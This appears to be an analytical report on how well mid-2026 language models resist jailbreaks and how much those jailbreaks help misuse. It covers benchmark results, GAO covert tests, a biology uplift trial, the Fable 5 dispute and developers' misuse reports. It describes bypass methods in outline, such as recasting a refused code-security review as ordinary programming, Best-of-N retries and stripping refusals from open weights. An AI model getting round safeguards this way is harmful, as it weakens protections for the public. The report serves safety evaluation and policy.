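The mid-2026 models from Anthropic and OpenAI are more robust than those from Google and xAI, and the gap is too large and consistent for these problems to explain. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In Cisco's multi-turn test, attacks succeeded less than 25% of the time against each of the nine Anthropic and OpenAI models, but more than 43% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and both versions of Grok 4.1 Fast. The companies' earlier models fell into the same two groups in the HarmBench scores from 2025.

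The evidence supports the view that OpenAI's newest models resist jailbreaks better than Google's, but it doesn't establish by how much. Single jailbreak attempts succeeded about four times as often against Gemini 4 Neon as against GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical misuse, and about twice as often on biological misuse. Neon is one of several Gemini 4 models, and others may do better or worse. But OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol also did better than Neon, so the gap isn't only due to comparing OpenAI's best model with a lesser one from Google.

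Anthropic and OpenAI can't be ranked against each other on these results. Both companies' models scored zero in FAR.AI's test. In Cisco's multi-turn test, Claude Opus 4.5 did better than GPT-5.4, but the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, at 12%, was level with the Claude models. The results also differ on which subjects companies protect best. Biology was the safest domain in FAR.AI's random search, but in Gray Swan's results all three models failed slightly more often on biology than on chemistry.

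Open-weight models have generally done worse than the best closed ones. DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.47 on HarmBench in the 2025 results, and *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models came last in a comparison of agent behavior. These results matter for misuse because anyone who downloads a model can run it without a classifier. They are weaker evidence that the models' own safety training is worse.

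The remaining gaps depend on more than how capable the models are. More capable models were only a little more robust in the competition that FAR.AI ran with Gray Swan, according to data presented in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. The speaker attributes the much larger differences between companies to deliberate spending on safeguards, such as separate classifiers and extra training. FAR.AI's later test results fit this account. Anthropic and OpenAI had been developing layered defences for a year or more before the test, and FAR.AI says that other developers could close most of the gap with methods that are already public.

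## From attack success to misuse risk

An attack success rate (ASR) measures only whether the model answers. Stronger safeguards make a model harder to jailbreak, but how much harm a jailbreak leads to depends on what happens after the model answers. The answer has to be correct and add something to what the person could already find, and the person then has to act on it competently before anyone notices and stops them.

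Suppose a rival baker wants to sell copies of the lemon cake. Within the rival's attempt budget, there is a 90% chance that the assistant gives a recipe and a 70% chance that the recipe is right. There is a 60% chance that the rival would have found a correct recipe in an old cookbook anyway, a 10% chance that they can bake it well enough to sell, and a 50% chance that they sell it before the bakery finds out. These numbers are invented. If the chances are independent, the risk that the assistant adds is

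$$\underbrace{0.9}_{\text{answered}}\times\underbrace{0.7}_{\text{correct}}\times\underbrace{0.4}_{\text{not found elsewhere}}\times\underbrace{0.1}_{\text{carried out}}\times\underbrace{0.5}_{\text{undetected}}\approx 1.3\%$$

The rival has a 3% chance of success with the cookbook alone and about 4.3% with the assistant as well. The difference is the uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with only their other resources. If no cookbook contained the recipe, the same 90% success rate would add 3.2 percentage points instead of 1.3.

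A high score from a grader that credits only specific and convincing answers is some evidence that an answer is correct, though the jailbreak tax shows that a convincing answer can still be wrong. Almost no jailbreak test measures the other three steps. The formula also treats the later steps as fixed, but a model could guide an attacker through carrying out the task or save them weeks of research. Measuring that kind of help requires a different kind of test.

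### Four covert tests by a government agency

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that all four gave feasible information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours.

According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), investigators randomly assigned each service to one of two attack scenarios and tested it once. They did not disclose which service produced which result. They checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

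Safeguards responded in every test, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. GAO tested more of the path to harm than most jailbreak benchmarks do, because it used the services as the public does, with monitoring in place, and had the answers checked for feasibility.

The information already existed, but GAO concluded that the services had assembled it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. That would be real uplift, because a person who would give up after a week of searching might finish if the work took only an afternoon.

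But GAO had no control group working on the same scenarios for the same 12 hours with only a search engine, so the tests did not measure how much time the services saved. If such a group had produced plans that were nearly as good, the uplift would have been small. GAO also notes that the time needed varies with the topic and the user's experience, and its investigators may have been better at this than most people with harmful intentions.

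Four tests are also too few to establish a success rate. Even if each test had a 47% chance of success, all four would succeed about one time in 20, so the results are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about half to 100%. GAO reports hours rather than attempts, so its results can't be compared with the ASR@N figures for Best-of-N. Nobody acted on the plans, so the tests don't show whether an attacker would have carried them out competently or been caught.

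The four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests. The investigators worked in April, before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. GAO's results are good evidence that a patient person using well-known methods could beat the safeguards of early 2026, but weaker evidence about the services people use now.

### A randomised trial in a laboratory

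In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The control group could use the internet but no chat models. No one taught either group how to do the tasks.

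The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chat models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without chat models (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The developers' safety classifiers were off during the trial, so participants did not have to get past them. Participants who used the models still mostly failed, even with the instructions the models gave them. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices had trouble recognising these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chat model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

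The models seemed to help with parts of the work. On the cell culture task, 69% of people with chat models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also finished that task about six days earlier. People with chat models got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers added a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that chat models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times, which includes no effect and a small disadvantage.

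So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without chat models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

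Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But their participants were beginners with four hours of training in using chat models, whereas a trained biologist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. The models also date from mid-2025, well over a year before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

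The GAO tests and the trial conflict less than they first appear to. GAO found that models can quickly assemble a plan that experts consider feasible, and Hong and colleagues found that novices with good models still struggle to do difficult work by hand. Neither result shows how much current models help. A trial on current models would ideally have three groups: one with no chat model, one with a model and its normal safeguards, and one with the safeguards removed. Comparing the last two would show how much harm the safeguards prevent, which ASR alone can't measure.

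### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had also given a few trusted organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model, so the public release relied on Fable 5's safeguards to block access to those abilities.

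Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of the safeguards. Willison (2026) quotes an account by Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report. The researchers gave several Claude models code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when they presented the work as an ordinary programming task. They turned its output into test scripts in a manual process with several steps.

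Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding with the White House by phone. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Jassy met with officials, who then decided to restrict the model, with President Trump's approval.

On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. It argued that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known. It added that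 recalling models over such findings as a general rule would halt new releases across the industry.

The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the company's first statement had not mentioned. But when Anthropic gave other models the same work, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

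This is strong evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker little uplift, but weaker evidence that the jailbreak couldn't produce more dangerous ones. Testing that would require trying the jailbreak on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no abilities that weaker models lack and unlocked only one kind of routine defensive work.

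Anthropic tested its own product and had a lot of money at stake. But it sought an outside review, and Moussouris concluded that the restrictions hurt cyber defence more than they helped. Willison agreed and argued that fixing security flaws is among the most important things a programming model does. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

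The government had a reasonable case for caution on 12 June, though its case for a lasting ban looks poor in hindsight. Someone had beaten the safeguards within three days of release, and it takes time to establish a jailbreak's scope. According to AI Safety Newsletter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks and to notify the government of malicious activity. The classifier Anthropic added to block the technique also flags harmless programming requests more often.

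### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic attributes part of the dispute to the lack of a common standard for jailbreak severity. It distinguishes universal jailbreaks from two less severe kinds. A minor jailbreak works only on probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a safety margin, while a narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. Anthropic considers Amazon's finding minor.

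An attack success rate (ASR) doesn't separate minor jailbreaks from harmful ones unless testers choose their requests to make that distinction. If most requests in a test set fall within the safety margin, the ASR could be high even though the model still withholds everything dangerous.

Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a scale with four criteria. The table lists them alongside what an ordinary jailbreak test could contribute.

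| Criterion | A jailbreak scores high if | Evidence from jailbreak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | it gives even experts much more than existing tools do | none, unless testers also try weaker models |
| Breadth | one technique works for many different harmful tasks | success rate of a fixed jailbreak over varied requests |
| Ease of weaponisation | turning it into an attack takes little human effort | number of attempts before the first success |
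| Discoverability | the technique is widely known and available online | none |

Best-of-N would score high for breadth on the 2024 models, and high for discoverability because Hughes and colleagues published it. Its score for ease is less clear. Anthropic's draft gives a low score to jailbreaks that need many retries, on the grounds that they take more human effort, but a program can make thousands of retries unattended. The money spent and the risk of suspension may be better measures of the burden on an attacker.

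The proposal, as published in June, has no rule for combining the four scores, and the choice of rule can change which jailbreak ranks higher. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 10. A famous, easy and broad jailbreak that gives no capability gain might score 0 for capability gain and 10 on the other three criteria, while a more dangerous one might score 9 for capability gain and 6 on the others. The harmless jailbreak has the higher average, 7.5 to 6.75. Multiplying the scores would give it zero, which fits the reasoning behind the lemon cake formula that no harm follows if any one step is missing.

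The capability gain also changes over time, even if the jailbreak stays the same. An output that only Fable 5 could produce in June would score high then, and low once a freely available model could match it.

### The weakest available model

Anthropic's argument that other models could do the same work relied on the more general idea that someone planning harm can choose among models. The risk therefore depends on the model that offers the best combination of ability and weak safeguards, and making another model more robust does little to reduce it.

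If a_m is the chance of getting an answer from model m, and c_m is the chance that the answer is good enough, a person who picks one model does best with

$$\max_m\,(a_m\times c_m)$$

Suppose the bakery's assistant reveals the plum cake recipe to 1% of persistent customers, and its recipe is right 90% of the time. A rival's assistant gives its version to anyone who asks, and that version is right 30% of the time. A persistent customer then has a 0.9% chance of getting a correct recipe from the bakery and a 30% chance from the rival, so the rival is the better choice. Making the bakery's assistant perfectly secure would leave the customer's best chance at 30%. If the bakery's assistant instead revealed the recipe to half of persistent customers, their best chance would rise to 45%.

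Open-weight models are the usual example of the weakest option. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, failed against an old public jailbreak in FAR.AI's May 2026 tests. People may not need a jailbreak for such models, because they can alter the model itself, as Arditi and colleagues did. GAO noted in an earlier briefing that cybercriminals can modify AI systems for malicious use. A company can't suspend someone who runs the model on their own computer or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

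An open-weight model's capabilities matter more than its ASR. A version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro that refused every jailbreak in FAR.AI's collection would protect against casual misuse, but someone with the technical skills could still remove the refusals.

The argument that a jailbreak adds little misuse risk holds only for abilities that weaker models share. If a model is the only source of an ability, every improvement in its resistance to jailbreaks lowers the risk. The government worried that this was true of Fable 5, which is why Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was the right test. The comparison gives no reassurance about abilities that only Mythos 5 has.

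Delaying misuse can also be very useful. If open-weight models catch up in a few months, good safeguards on the leading models give defenders those months to find and fix software flaws first. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected security teams for this kind of work. Delay helps more with these flaws, which people can fix, than with knowledge that stays dangerous.

The argument would also let every company excuse a weak safeguard by pointing to a competitor's weaker one, so the least careful company would set the standard for all of them. In its June statement, Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by arguing that its safeguards kept the risk comparable to that of models already on the market. That fairly describes the risk Fable 5 added, but it works as a defense only if the existing level of risk was acceptable.

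People who misuse AI don't always choose the model with the weakest safeguards. They may prefer a model they know, or one that does the job better. Anthropic has found spies and criminals using Claude even though open tools for automating attacks are freely available.

### What developers have found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from fraud and surveillance to attempts to develop weapons. Anthropic describes uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth, and considers the uplift for computer attacks substantial.

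One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used AI to automate much of its work against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In another case, criminals stole login credentials belonging to more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Both operations involved long sequences of tasks, unlike a test set of single messages, and many of the individual steps would look like ordinary programming.

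The criminals also spent roughly three weeks using an AI access key stolen from one victim to attack others. Suspending an account deters attackers less when the account belongs to someone else.

Attempts to misuse models for weapons have progressed less. Associated Press' *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) reports that Claude users in northern Yemen tried to develop advanced missiles. They tested a guided rocket, which failed, and never fielded a working device. As in the laboratory trial, access to a model did not guarantee that users could do the work competently, though one failure doesn't rule out that Claude helped them.

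*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's systems refused to help write a grant application for research that would have made a virus spread more easily. Scientists often write grant applications, so a classifier that blocks such requests will sometimes block legitimate work too.

OpenAI's account a year earlier was more reassuring. IT Brew (2025) reports that the company had disrupted several groups trying to misuse its models but saw no evidence that attackers had gained novel offensive capabilities from them. The two accounts are compatible because an attacker who does familiar things ten times faster can do far more damage without any new capability, and because models improved a good deal between the two reports.

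Apart from one case of illicitly copying a model's abilities, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models. The safeguards may partly explain this. But Fable 5 was available for only about two months of the period the report covers, and a company can report only the misuse it detects. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, not typical ones, so we can't tell from the report how common misuse is or what share of attempts succeed.

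The same caution applies to reports from outside the companies. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. These cases show that some people with violent intentions use chat models. To establish uplift, investigators would also need evidence of what the attackers could have done without the models.

### Two readings of a high success rate

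In April 2026, scientists described getting advice on biological weapons from chatbots. According to SFist (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded that the answers reflected public information and didn't enable real-world harm. One expert compared the current protections to a "flimsy wooden fence". Other experts pointed out that an attack would still take considerable expertise.

The fence comparison is about whether safeguards work, and a high ASR is good evidence that they don't. This matters even if today's answers are harmless, because a model that provides easily found information under repeated attempts may provide more dangerous information in the same way. Developers can't always tell in advance when a model will become able to give dangerous help, and a company that has tolerated an 80% ASR until then will have to fix its safeguards in a hurry.

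An average attack success rate is a poor guide to how well a model resists requests about weapons, because companies protect some subjects much more heavily than others, as FAR.AI's leaderboard showed. Companies reply that their models give attackers little uplift, and the laboratory trial supports them, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025. GAO's finding weakens that reply, because public information can still become more dangerous once a model has collected and organised it.

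Comparing the ASRs of models with very different abilities can mislead, because a more capable model can add more risk even if its ASR is lower. In a hypothetical example, an old model answers 90% of determined attackers, and its answer raises an attacker's chance of causing serious harm by 0.01 percentage points. A new model answers only 5%, but its answer raises that chance by one percentage point. For each attacker, the old model adds 0.009 percentage points of risk and the new one adds 0.05, more than five times as much.

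Comparing attack success rates (ASRs) is more useful within one model than across models. If the other steps stay the same, halving the ASR halves the added risk, so a developer can use the change in ASR to judge whether a new classifier is worth the extra refusals. The test should allow as many attempts as a real attacker could make, and it should use requests where an answer would give real uplift.

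Even an attack success rate of zero can become outdated without any change to the model. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, notes that by January 2026 testers had made 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's improved classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, though they did find narrower ones (CNAS, 2026). The next month, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a more powerful automated attack.
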